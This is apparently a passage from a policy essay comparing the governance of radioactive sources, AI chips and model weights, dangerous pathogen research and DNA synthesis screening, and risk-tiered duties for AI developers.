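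The IAEA also lets judgement override the ratio. Some of the nuclear batteries that power remote equipment would fall into Category 2 on activity alone, but the agency places all of them in Category 1 because they are often left unattended. It also moves certain weaker radiography sources up to Category 2 because that work has had so many accidents.

### The duties, and the rule for adding sources together

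A national regulator can use the categories to decide where to focus its licensing, inspection, security and emergency planning. An IAEA code of conduct recommends that every country keep a register of at least its Category 1 and 2 sources. Regulators should consider a national register for Category 3 sources. The code also recommends that Category 1 and 2 sources cross a border only with notice from the exporting state and, where appropriate, consent from the importing state. Both states should check that the recipient has permission to hold the source. The code is not a treaty, and it includes an exception for unusual circumstances.

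Sorting sources one at a time leaves an obvious gap, since a store might hold many weak sources that are dangerous together. The IAEA's answer is to add up the ratios:

aggregate A/D = Σₙ (Σᵢ Aᵢ,ₙ ÷ Dₙ).

Here Aᵢ,ₙ is the activity of each source i containing material n, and Dₙ is the D-value of that material. For example, a storeroom might hold five caesium gauges, each in Category 3 with a typical ratio of 1.9. Their total is 9.5, which is still Category 3. If the owner adds one cobalt gauge with a ratio of 6.2, the total rises to 15.7 and the room moves into Category 2. Because the formula adds ratios instead of activities, it works for any mixture of materials.

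American guidance published by North Carolina's health department includes a version of this rule. The holder divides the amount of each material by its "quantity of concern" and adds the results. If the total is above 1, the whole collection falls under the stricter regime. The IAEA's guide leaves the decision to aggregate to the regulator, who has to know which sources are in the same place. That can be difficult when the owner bought them at different times from different suppliers.

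### Goiânia, 1987

In September 1987, two men took the radiation head of a cancer-treatment machine from an abandoned clinic in Goiânia, Brazil, and sold it for scrap. It contained caesium-137 powder, which glowed in the dark. People shared the powder with relatives and neighbours, and some put it on their skin. Four of them died. More than 100,000 people came forward for testing, which found contamination on or in about 250 of them. Workers had to demolish several houses and remove contaminated soil.

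The source had an activity of about 51 TBq. Caesium-137 has a D-value of 0.1 TBq, so

A/D = 51 ÷ 0.1 = 510.

By its ratio alone, the Goiânia source would be in Category 2, at about half the threshold for Category 1. But the IAEA recommends Category 1 for all caesium teletherapy sources, which treat patients with a beam from outside the body, even though the strongest in its table has a ratio of only 560. The Goiânia source would therefore be in Category 1 today. This makes little difference for registration and trade, because the code's recommendations on them are the same for both categories.

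The accident shows what the ratio leaves out. According to the IAEA, scattering a Category 2 quantity by fire or explosion would be very unlikely to kill or permanently injure anyone, even nearby. But people in Goiânia spread the powder by hand and stayed in contact with it because they did not know what it was. The categories also exclude clean-up costs, which vary too much between countries to compare, and wider social and economic damage. A city with four deaths and a large area to decontaminate may well regard the clean-up costs and wider damage as the main harm.

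A system of categories would have helped little unless someone had kept track of the machine after the clinic closed. The IAEA calls a source that is no longer under any control an orphan source, and the licence its first owner held does nothing to protect people from it.

### Tests of the licensing system

Even regulators with good records depend on the checks made before anyone buys a source. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, has tested the American system several times and reported weaknesses in 2007, 2016 and 2022. It found that the system did not reliably keep sources away from people with no legitimate reason to have them. The problem lay below Category 2, where checks are lighter. The aggregation rule matters most there, because several weaker sources can together reach the Category 2 level.

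The Nuclear Regulatory Commission responded by strengthening its checks on unfamiliar applicants and later began work on stricter licence verification for Category 3 sources. A common weakness of tiered systems is that regulators focus on the top tier, which gives people who want to avoid scrutiny a reason to look just below it. Stricter checks at the lower level reduce the problem, but they affect many more hospitals and businesses, nearly all of them honest.

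### Advanced chips as the scarce input

Developers need data, algorithms and computing power to train a powerful AI model. Data and algorithms are information, so they spread easily. Computing power comes from chips, and the most capable models require many advanced ones. If AI has an equivalent of fissile material, advanced chips are the obvious candidate.

Kembery's *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) gives three reasons why regulators find chips convenient, but argues that this may not last. First, large data centres are expensive, which limits how many developers a regulator has to watch. Second, the amount of computation gives a rough idea of a model's abilities before training ends, so some laws use it as a threshold. Third, chips are physical objects. Kembery quotes *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024), which describes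 computing power as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". "Excludable" means that a supplier can refuse to provide it. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so a government that controls those companies' exports can influence who gets them.

The United States has done this since October 2022, when it began requiring licences to export the most advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia, the leading designer, then sold versions that fell just under the limits, and a year later the government widened the rules to cover them. In April 2025 the government restricted a weaker chip, but it then loosened its policy. It allowed sales of that chip again in the summer, and in December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell a considerably more powerful one to approved Chinese customers.

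Chip controls differ from safeguards in two ways that this history shows. The first redesign worked around the limit in the rules, as happened in the licensing tests, but it was legal and quick. The controls are also a national policy that one government can relax in a trade negotiation, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty binds its members to permanent duties. In addition, the American rules aim mainly at a rival state and do little about an individual or small group, who could rent computing time without importing a chip.

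Proposals to verify how owners use their AI chips are meant to work more like nuclear safeguards. Owners would register their chips and declare their large training runs. The chips could record their work and confirm their approximate location, which would make smuggling easier to detect. Inspectors would compare the chips' records with the owners' declarations.

Inspectors of AI chips would face a harder task than IAEA inspectors, who have learned most of what matters once they find the right amount of plutonium in the right place. A chip in the right place might be training a weather model or a model that can write malicious software. To tell which, inspectors would have to examine the computation itself, which developers regard as a commercial secret. An owner could also split a large training run into pieces that looked ordinary, much as a thief could take a few grams of plutonium a day.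 The IAEA can add up the grams because it knows what a gram of plutonium is, but chip inspectors would find it much harder to tell which pieces of computation belonged together.

### How fissile material, chips and model weights compare

Chips are only an input for producing model weights, and the nuclear analogy looks very different depending on which of the two is compared to plutonium.

| | Fissile material | Advanced chips | Model weights |
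|---|---|---|---|
| Can the holder copy it? | No | No, a specialised factory has to make each one | Yes, at almost no cost |
| Does use consume it? | Yes | No, though chips wear out or become obsolete | No |
| How much does a given result take? | An amount that physics limits | Less each year as training methods improve | One copy |
| Can an inspector find it? | Radiation and environmental traces help | Large clusters need buildings, power and cooling | A copy fits on ordinary storage media |
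| Can a government take it back? | Yes, if it finds the material | Yes, if it finds the chips | Not once copies have spread |

Whether an ingredient gets used up affects how long oversight of it has to last. The IAEA explains that safeguards on nuclear material can end once someone has consumed it, diluted it until it is useless, or made it practically irrecoverable. Training a model doesn't use up a chip. A chip that trained a harmless model last month can train a dangerous one this month, so oversight has to last as long as the chip works.

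Material accounting can reveal that a kilogram of plutonium is missing, but it cannot detect the theft of model weights, because copying a file leaves the original in place. The concept of a significant quantity does not apply either, since a single copy is enough. The aggregation rule also fails because it assumes that danger grows with the amount someone holds, and a hundred copies of a model give a person no more knowledge than one.

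*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025), a comparison of AI with earlier technologies, likens AI to nuclear technology in its consequences, because some failures may be catastrophic and irreversible. But fission requires rare materials and complex infrastructure, while models spread cheaply after their release, so Makrehchi doubts that treaties modelled on arms control could keep up. He still recommends export controls and the tracking of computing power, among other measures. He argues from historical analogy and does not test whether such measures work.

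Advocates of chip controls can accept nearly all of this and reply that a model has to be trained before it can be copied, and that training the most capable models still takes large numbers of scarce chips. A government that controls those chips can influence who creates the next generation of models and require precautions before the weights exist. Chips also limit what people can do with a stolen or published model, since running many copies of a large model takes a lot of hardware. This is a good reply, but it means that chip controls apply to developers and need to be backed by protection of the weights, because one theft or publication ends their effect on that model.

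The reply also depends on how much computation a dangerous capability requires, and that amount is falling. A better design can somewhat reduce the plutonium a bomb needs, but physics sets a limit. No one knows of a comparable limit for AI near present levels. Kembery cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the efficiency of language models doubles every 8.4 months on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 13 months. If this trend continues for five years, a capability that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 70 chips of the same type. It would take about 400 at the slow end of the interval and about 4 at the fast end.

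A regulator could track 10,000 chips in one building fairly easily. But 70 would fit into a few racks in an ordinary server room, and a rule strict enough to cover them would also cover universities, hospitals and many businesses. The estimate describes past progress, which Kembery warns could plateau, and it doesn't show which capabilities are dangerous. Still, it points to the main weakness in regulating chips like fissile material. The IAEA has been able to keep its significant quantity of plutonium at 8 kg, whereas a chip threshold tied to a particular danger would have to keep falling, and each reduction would cover more harmless users. Controlling chips would then delay the spread of a capability but not permanently limit who could have it.

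## Controlling research and supply: dangerous biology

Pathogens, the organisms that cause disease, are in some ways more like a file of model weights than like plutonium. Bacteria copy themselves, whereas chips have to be made in a factory. In good conditions the common gut bacterium *E. coli* divides about every twenty minutes, so one cell could in principle have a billion descendants ten hours later. A thief would need only a trace of a culture, and the owner would find nothing missing, so material accounts like the IAEA's would not reveal the theft. Many pathogens also live in the wild, including the anthrax bacterium, which can survive in soil for decades.

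Governments have therefore concentrated on who may do hazardous work and who may buy the materials for it. A sample is of little use to someone who cannot keep it alive, grow it and handle it safely. Most people who can do so work in laboratories that a regulator can find. Accidents also happen in those laboratories, like the infections that Klotz and Sylvester counted. Anyone without a sample has to get a first one from nature, another laboratory or a company that makes DNA to order. Controls on that first sample do little once the wrong person has it, so they have to work before then.

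The United States has built up four layers of control: containment rules for laboratories, a list of restricted organisms, review of risky research before the government pays for it, and checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

### Biosafety levels

Laboratories match their precautions to the danger of the work using a scale of four biosafety levels. The American scale comes from a manual that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) first published in 1984.

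| Level | Typical organisms | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strains not known to make healthy adults ill | Good laboratory practice on an open bench |
| 2 | *Salmonella* and other moderate hazards | Limited access, and a ventilated cabinet for work that could create splashes or airborne droplets |
| 3 | Tuberculosis bacteria and others that cause serious disease when inhaled | Two sets of doors, air that flows inwards, all open work in cabinets |
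| 4 | Ebola and similar viruses, often fatal and hard to treat | Sealed suits with their own air supply, or sealed cabinets, in an isolated area |

A laboratory's required biosafety level depends on both the organism and the work done with it. The laboratory may have to move up a level if it grows large volumes of the organism or does something likely to release it into the air.

The manual is advisory, but NIH makes its own containment guidelines a condition of its grants. Those guidelines also set stricter rules for reporting accidents at higher containment levels. According to NIH's (2026) summary of the current rules, an institution must immediately report overt exposures at level 2, and both overt and potential exposures at levels 3 and 4. It has up to thirty days to report other significant accidents.

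The NIH guidelines date from the 1970s and apply to research with recombinant or synthetic DNA, so they don't cover unaltered natural pathogens. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed a replacement that would cover all biological hazards and cut paperwork for low-risk work. Comments closed on 19 October 2026, and the old guidelines apply until NIH adopts a final version.

Containment protects people outside the laboratory from accidents. It does much less against an employee who has a key and means to do harm.

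### The Select Agent list

In 1995 an American with ties to white supremacists ordered plague bacteria by mail from a culture collection. Congress responded with a law regulating transfers of dangerous organisms. In 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to politicians and journalists. The letters caused 22 infections and five deaths, and cleaning the postal buildings cost over $200 million, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. In 2002 Congress extended the controls to possession of such organisms.

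The CDC and the Department of Agriculture keep a list of several dozen "select agents", which are organisms and toxins that could severely threaten public health or farming. Any laboratory that holds one must register, secure it and keep records. The FBI checks everyone who will have access, and the law bars some groups, including people convicted of serious crimes. Since 2012 the most dangerous agents have formed a top tier, and laboratories that hold them must also keep assessing whether their staff are suitable. Small quantities of listed toxins are exempt, much as very weak radioactive sources are.

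These rules are ordinary law, so they bind private companies as well as universities. In the misuse formula, registration lowers N, and the FBI's checks are meant to lower p.

Licensing checks cannot identify everyone who would misuse a pathogen. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's biodefence laboratory with authorised access to the bacterium, sent the anthrax letters. He died in 2008 before any trial, and a National Research Council panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not settle where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, a licensing system would probably have approved the attacker.

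### From Asilomar to the bird-flu papers

A laboratory can follow every containment rule, register every agent, and still make a pathogen more dangerous. To prevent this, somebody has to review the experiment itself.

In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to pause certain experiments that joined DNA from different species. About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could resume if the containment matched the estimated risk, but that a few experiments should wait. They also recommended using weakened host organisms that could not survive outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health based its first guidelines on these recommendations in 1976. The participants focused on accidents and largely left deliberate misuse aside.

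After the anthrax letters, misuse became the main concern. In 2004, a National Research Council committee led by the geneticist Gerald Fink named seven kinds of experiment that deserved review before they began, such as making a vaccine ineffective or making a pathogen spread more easily. The committee preferred review by scientists to new secrecy rules. The government followed its recommendation to create an advisory board on biosecurity.

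The board's hardest case came in 2011, after Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had separately produced versions of the H5N1 bird-flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual animal model for human flu. H5N1 has killed about half of the people with confirmed infections, but it hardly ever spreads between people. The researchers argued that their results would help health authorities recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. Critics replied that attackers could use the work as instructions and that an accident with such a virus could start a pandemic.

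In December 2011 the board advised the journals to leave out the details. Flu researchers paused similar work. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised manuscripts and reversed its advice, and both papers appeared in full that year. Whether or not publication was right, the board had seen the work too late, because the viruses already existed and many people knew roughly how the teams had made them.

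### How review became prohibition

The US policy of March 2012 moved the review earlier, to the funding stage. It applied only when a project used one of 15 named agents or toxins and could be expected to produce one of seven outcomes. The list of agents left out the SARS and MERS coronaviruses, so the policy would not have covered an experiment that made one of them more transmissible.

The US government paused funding for some work on flu, SARS and MERS in 2014. In 2017 it replaced the pause with guidance for research likely to create or enhance a potential pandemic pathogen. Under that guidance, the health department reviewed such projects before funding them, but it reviewed only a handful.

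In May 2024 the government combined the two systems into one policy with two categories. Category 1 covered work on a longer list of agents if it could have any of nine outcomes, and the institution and its funding agency would oversee it. Category 2 covered work expected to make a pathogen with pandemic potential more dangerous, which also needed department-level review. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research and called for a new policy within 120 days.

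The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) took more than a year to complete. It is dated 20 July and replaces the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. It forbids federal funding for work on any biological agent if the work seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, and the result could seriously harm society. The outcomes include greater transmissibility, resistance to treatment and the re-creation of an extinct pathogen. The 2012 policy listed almost the same seven outcomes but required only a review, and only for work on 15 agents.

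Work that could potentially have such an outcome can still receive money, but only after several checks:

1. The lead scientist decides whether the project might fall under the definition and attests to this in writing.
2. If it might, the scientist and a committee at the institution, with at least five qualified members, weigh its risks and benefits before applying.
3. If an agency is interested, they prepare a full assessment and a plan to change the experiment so that it cannot turn into prohibited work.
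4. A single independent body reviews these documents, normally within 90 days, and makes a recommendation to the agency.
5. The committee checks the project at least once a year. If the work may have become prohibited, the scientist must stop at once and tell the agency within 24 hours.

The independent body may also audit up to a quarter of the attestations in which scientists reported no concern. For a failure to report, a scientist or an institution can lose current grants and up to five years of eligibility for new ones.

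As of December 2026, the new system is only partly in place. The independent body was due by 18 October and guidance for institutions by 17 November. Institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up their committees. The 2025 suspension stays in force until agencies have issued their guidance and the review bodies exist, so federal money for the prohibited work is unavailable whether or not the new system is in place. The Select Agent rules have not changed.

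The largest gap in oversight is privately funded research. An institution that takes federal funds must evaluate all its life-science research and report risky work funded by others. A company with no federal funding is only "strongly encouraged" to do something similar, and the government acknowledges that stopping risky work at such a company would take legislation.

### Screening DNA orders

Someone without a sample of a virus may be able to build one from its published genetic sequence. Researchers demonstrated this in 2002 when they made poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) begins its history of screening with that experiment. Synthetic DNA helps with only one of the two major steps in re-creating a pathogen, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding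 and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*. But most people need a supplier to make the DNA, and the supplier can refuse the order.

When a company screens an order, software compares the sequence with those of known dangerous organisms, and staff check that the customer is a real person or institution with a legitimate use for it. Companies began screening orders before governments asked them to, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*, and the health department issued final guidance in 2010. The guidance has since been revised but is still a recommendation, according to *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a page by the department's preparedness office, ASPR.

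A framework of April 2024 went further and made screening a condition of federal research money. Researchers who took such money could buy only from suppliers that screened. Executive Order 14292 then called for its revision within 90 days, but the replacement came 15 months after that deadline. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by staff of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, describes what the White House issued on 5 November 2026:

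- People and institutions with federal life-science funding may buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from certified suppliers.
- A certified supplier must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
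- A benchtop machine must refuse any job that verified software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
- NIST will test suppliers and software by trying to get dangerous orders past them.

The main improvement over 2024 is that someone other than the supplier will check whether screening works. The duties phase in over 340 days and take full effect in October 2027.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report based on *Science*'s coverage, describes concerns from critics who welcomed the policy. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worries that people could divide an order among suppliers, none of whom would see the whole. This is the aggregation problem again, and it is harder to solve than with radioactive sources because different companies hold the records of the parts. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy does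 not cover benchtop machines already in use, though it encourages makers to buy them back. She also notes that scientists can alter an organism without ordering a synthetic genome. Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts that NIST will have enough money for all its new tasks.

The share of suppliers that screen orders matters as much as how accurately they screen. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) propose targets for 2030 on behalf of the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio. More than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the second figure refers to the suppliers that screen, about 72% of all suppliers would stop a dangerous order, and a buyer who chose a supplier at random would have a 28% chance of getting the order filled. If refusals had no consequences,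 a buyer who tried three suppliers would have a 63% chance that at least one filled the order. If the first refusal led to an arrest, the chance would stay at 28%. This calculation assumes that buyers cannot tell which suppliers are lax. Monrad and colleagues therefore add a target that policies and disclosures should keep buyers unsure which suppliers those are.

### Which duties bind

Congress could make screening mandatory for all gene-synthesis providers. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741), which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026, would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require it, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). The House has a bipartisan counterpart, H.R. 10197, and there are also narrower bills. An open letter in June called for mandatory screening. Its signatories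 included executives of American DNA manufacturers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), a page by one of the letter's organisers. Manufacturers have a commercial reason to want a law, since companies that screen carefully compete with others that avoid the expense.

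The British government published voluntary screening guidance for synthetic DNA in October 2024. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would impose legal duties on companies that sell synthetic DNA in the EU, but the European Parliament and the member states must agree to it.

| Control | Whom it covers | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Select Agent rules | Anyone who holds a listed agent | Binding law |
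| NIH containment guidelines | Institutions with NIH support that work with recombinant or synthetic DNA | Binding as a grant condition |
| US research policy, July 2026 | Recipients of federal life-science money | Binding as a funding condition, with some deadlines in January 2027 |
| US screening policy, November 2026 | The same recipients and, through them, their suppliers | Phasing in until October 2027 |
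| US health department's screening guidance | Suppliers, customers and machine makers | Voluntary |
| S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 | Gene-synthesis suppliers, whoever funds the customer | Bills |
| UK screening guidance, 2024 | Suppliers and customers | Voluntary |
| EU Biotech Act | Suppliers in the EU market | Proposal |

Of these, only the Select Agent rules bind people in the United States regardless of who pays for their work. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its current term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and a sponsor will have to reintroduce it.

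In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers will want access to the American market. That is plausible for large exporters, but a supplier that sells only at home, or only to private customers, has no such reason to comply.

### Names or functions

The first American policies relied on lists of organisms. A list is easy to apply, because a laboratory knows whether it holds the plague bacterium, and a court can determine this too. But an organism's name is only a rough guide to danger, because some genes of a listed organism are harmless and an unlisted organism may be deadly.

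The 2024 screening framework shows how a list works for DNA. As the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security describes it, software examined each stretch of 200 nucleotides and looked for the closest known match, in the DNA itself or in the protein it would encode. If the closest match belonged to a regulated agent, the supplier had to treat the order as a concern, unless an identical stretch also occurred in an unregulated organism. Without this exception, screening would produce many false alarms, because related species share much of their DNA, as the anthrax bacterium and ordinary soil bacteria do.

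Control by function is based on what a sequence does, such as producing a toxin or helping a virus enter human cells. It can cover a dangerous gene from an unlisted source and exempt a harmless gene from a listed one. But biologists often cannot tell what an unfamiliar sequence does without testing it, and the effect may depend on the organism that carries it.

The framework was due to move in this direction on 13 October 2026. Eleven days before the deadline, *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) pointed out that the government had not issued the guidance it had promised suppliers. The White House replaced the framework three weeks after the deadline. Under the new policy, NIST will maintain a list of sequences of concern and an algorithm for identifying them, which suggests a mixture of the two approaches.

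AI design tools make the choice more urgent. Comparison with known sequences works because natural proteins that do the same job usually have similar sequences. But a protein's function depends largely on its shape, and quite different sequences can produce a similar shape. Design software can propose sequences unlike anything in nature, so resemblance to a listed organism becomes a less reliable sign of danger. In computer tests published in October 2025, some AI-redesigned proteins evaded the screening software. The researchers did not show that the designs would be dangerous, and companies issued fixes before publication.

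Whole organisms pose the same problem on a larger scale. In August 2026 *Science* published work from Stanford and the Arc Institute in which AI designed the genomes of 16 working viruses. The viruses infect only bacteria, and the researchers hope they will have medical uses, but no list could have named them in advance.

The July research policy also drops the list, a change the U.S. Government calls a shift to a "risk-based approach". The policy applies if experts in the field would expect a prohibited outcome with "non-trivial likelihood", and it excludes outcomes that are possible but highly unlikely. It can now cover research on SARS and MERS, which the list left out. But scientists now have to predict the result of an experiment that nobody has done, instead of checking whether an organism is on a list.

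### The burden on harmless research

Scientists complain mainly about that uncertainty. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute, reports that even the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, thinks the policy could prove too lax or too strict. Gronvall expects it to discourage infectious-disease research generally. Experts in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) add that limits on carefully regulated work could leave the United States less prepared for the next outbreak.

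The incentives support their concern. A scientist who wrongly reports no risk may lose five years of funding, whereas one who reports too much faces extra paperwork and a review of about three months. A cautious scientist will report doubtful cases or avoid them, and the avoided projects will not appear in any statistics because nobody proposes them.

The 2025 suspension provides some evidence of overreach. It stopped 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is usually treatable. It also halted some antibody work that had no direct connection with a pathogen. Forty projects is a very small share of the tens of thousands of grants that NIH funds, but the selection is strange if the aim was to prevent pandemics. The suspension came before the new definitions, so it is weaker evidence of how the independent body will decide.

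Supporters reply that the top tier is meant to be small. Jay Bhattacharya, the director of NIH, says in MyChesCo's *HHS Bars Federal Funding for High-Risk Gain-of-Function Research* that the great majority of biomedical research is beneficial and that the strictest scrutiny is for work with extraordinary risks. The policy does not prohibit developing vaccines and other medical products, and it allows a 30-day review in emergencies. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, who writes for a group that campaigns against risky virus research, welcomes the case-by-case review of borderline projects and argues that no set of lists could anticipate everything biologists might do.

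Wain-Hobson is right about lists, but case-by-case review helps only if the reviewers clear harmless projects quickly. The independent body has to publish a yearly report on its recommendations. If it clears nearly everything but takes the full 90 days, the scientists' objection will look much stronger. A short delay would be worth it to prevent even one pandemic, but the government has not published an estimate of how likely that is. The break-even calculation for air cargo showed that the size of a disaster proves little without such an estimate.

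### What AI regulators can borrow

The best-known idea that AI oversight has borrowed from biology is graded containment, which means stricter precautions for more dangerous material. The AI company Anthropic named its AI Safety Levels after the biosafety levels, and they follow the same principle. The match is imperfect because a laboratory usually knows which organism is in a vial before opening it, while a developer learns much of what a new model can do only after training it.

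Gain-of-function research is the closer parallel here because its results are also uncertain. Its oversight procedure could be applied to AI fairly directly. A developer would assess a planned training run before it started, an independent body would review the doubtful cases, and the developer would have to stop and report if the model turned out to be more dangerous than expected. The bird-flu dispute is a good argument for doing this early, since a later review cannot undo the theft or publication of a model's weights.

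Regulators could also have companies that sell advanced chips or rent out large amounts of computing power verify their customers, as DNA companies do. But a company that rents out chips would have the same trouble as a chip inspector in telling what its customers are making, whereas a DNA company can read the sequence it is about to make.

Most American rules on dangerous biology have force because universities need federal grants. Attaching similar conditions to grants would do little to control the largest AI developers, which rely on private investment and sales. Regulating them would require legislation of a kind that Congress has not yet passed even for DNA suppliers.

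The most important difference is that a biological design must be physically made before it can cause harm. The July policy relies on this, leaving purely computational research alone unless a foreign "entity of concern" takes part, and applying once a project plans to create the agent. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that, for AI itself, the government chose to monitor developments through a group of agencies instead of banning funding.

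Someone who used an AI model for the design would therefore still have to order the DNA, and trials of AI help in the laboratory suggest that the remaining work is hard. AI companies have good reason to support DNA screening, because a supplier's refusal can stop an attack even after a model's safeguards have failed. Malicious software has no equivalent step. Someone who has downloaded a capable open-weight model can use it to write the program and then run it on an ordinary computer, without ordering anything from a supplier.

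## Graded duties for AI developers

Someone who wants to misuse an AI model has to get it from a developer, either as a service or as a file. For malicious software, the developer may be the last party a regulator can oblige to act before an attack. Several governments now impose duties on developers according to risk, with few or no duties for most AI systems and many for a small group.

### The case for tiers

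Supporters of graded duties point out that AI systems vary widely. The same law may have to cover a program that sorts invoices and a model that can break into a hospital's network. Licensing both like nuclear plants would waste effort on the invoice program, and exempting both would leave the hospital unprotected. Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, adds that risk tiers make a government state its priorities, let it concentrate scarce staff on the worst hazards, and help it weigh a technology's dangers against its benefits.

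The top tier can also be small. The most capable systems, known as frontier models, cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of American companies making them at five to ten. A government could watch that many companies closely. A start-up would face the heavy duties only if it began making frontier models itself.

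A legislature that wants tiered duties has to decide what to grade (uses, models or firms) and how to measure it. It must then set the duties for each tier and choose who checks that developers comply.

### Uses, models or firms

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 sets duties mainly according to how AI is used. It prohibits a few uses, such as social scoring. It classes others, including recruitment, credit checks and law enforcement, as high-risk and requires risk management, human oversight, and adequate accuracy and security for them. For chatbots and deepfakes, the main duty is to tell people that AI is involved. Most other uses carry almost no duties.

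Grading duties by use suits harms that lawful users cause. If a bank's software unfairly rejects borrowers, regulators can find the bank, and it has staff responsible for compliance. Use-based tiers do little about a bomb-in-a-box scenario, because someone who wants a chatbot's help to make a poison will not comply with a duty to assess risks, and the poisoning is already a crime.

They can also cover much harmless activity. Until March 2025, Texas legislators considered HB 1709, a bill that would have applied to AI with a material effect on people's access to jobs and services. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a firm might have needed an impact assessment to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm determines who sees the advertisement.

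Grading models puts the duty on the developer, who can test a model and add safeguards before anyone else has it. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that many risks are not properties of a single model. A spy may steal a training method, or an employee may sabotage the company's security. Hundreds of small models may work together on a task that none could complete alone. Developers also keep altering and combining their models, so a law that applies to each new model has to define what counts as new.

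They propose regulating the firm instead. They suggest, as an example, covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI. They compare AI companies to banks, where a failure of internal controls can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. A medicine that has left the factory, by contrast, rarely becomes riskier because of anything its maker does later. A covered developer would report at regular intervals on any dangerous capabilities it had found and the precautions it had taken, so nobody would need to decide which models were new.

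A company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay under the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already look through such arrangements in banking and labour law, and that an attempt would be obvious in an industry with so few large firms.

Firm-based regulation has a more serious gap in bomb-in-a-box scenarios. It covers a developer only while it is large, and it doesn't cover the people who later hold the weights. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that if dangerous capabilities spread well behind the frontier, regulating the leading firms would still be necessary but might not be adequate. They admit they have no very good answer for the remaining systems, but mention limits on possessing powerful models, which would threaten personal liberty, and heavy investment in more resilient infrastructure.

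A law can regulate both firms and models by using a firm's size to decide who is covered and requiring a separate assessment before each release. This combination seems sensible because theft and sabotage concern the whole firm, while publishing weights is a decision about one model.

### Compute, revenue and capability

Most laws that grade models start with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP and California's is 10^26.

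A developer can estimate training compute before training begins. For example, 10,000 chips that each carry out 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would together perform 4 × 10^18 a second. A model trained on them would pass the European threshold after about 29 days and the Californian one after about 289. A regulator can therefore identify which runs to watch early enough to ask for precautions.

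But compute is only a rough guide to danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that no research shows that models become particularly likely to cause a catastrophe at 10^26 FLOP. California's legislature chose that figure to capture the next generation of models in an earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. At about the same time, OpenAI released o1, which gained much of its ability from a different kind of training and from using more computation on each answer. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding, although it almost certainly used too little compute to be covered.

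Counting the operations is also difficult. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should include the compute that generated artificial training data, or a run that failed and had to restart. In 2025, industry observers estimated that the refinement after a model's main training run made up 10% to 20% of total training compute. If the main run takes 9 × 10^25 operations and refinement makes up 15% of the total, the total is about 1.06 × 10^26. The model would then cross a threshold of 10^26 only if the law counts refinement.

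Revenue and spending are much easier to check, since companies already keep accounts. Using them also spares small firms. However, they measure how well a company can afford regulation, and a rich company may make nothing dangerous.

The remaining option is to test for dangerous capabilities directly. This comes closest to what a regulator wants to know, but it can be done only after at least some of the training. If a developer's duties begin only when it finds that a model can help build a weapon, the developer also has a reason not to test.

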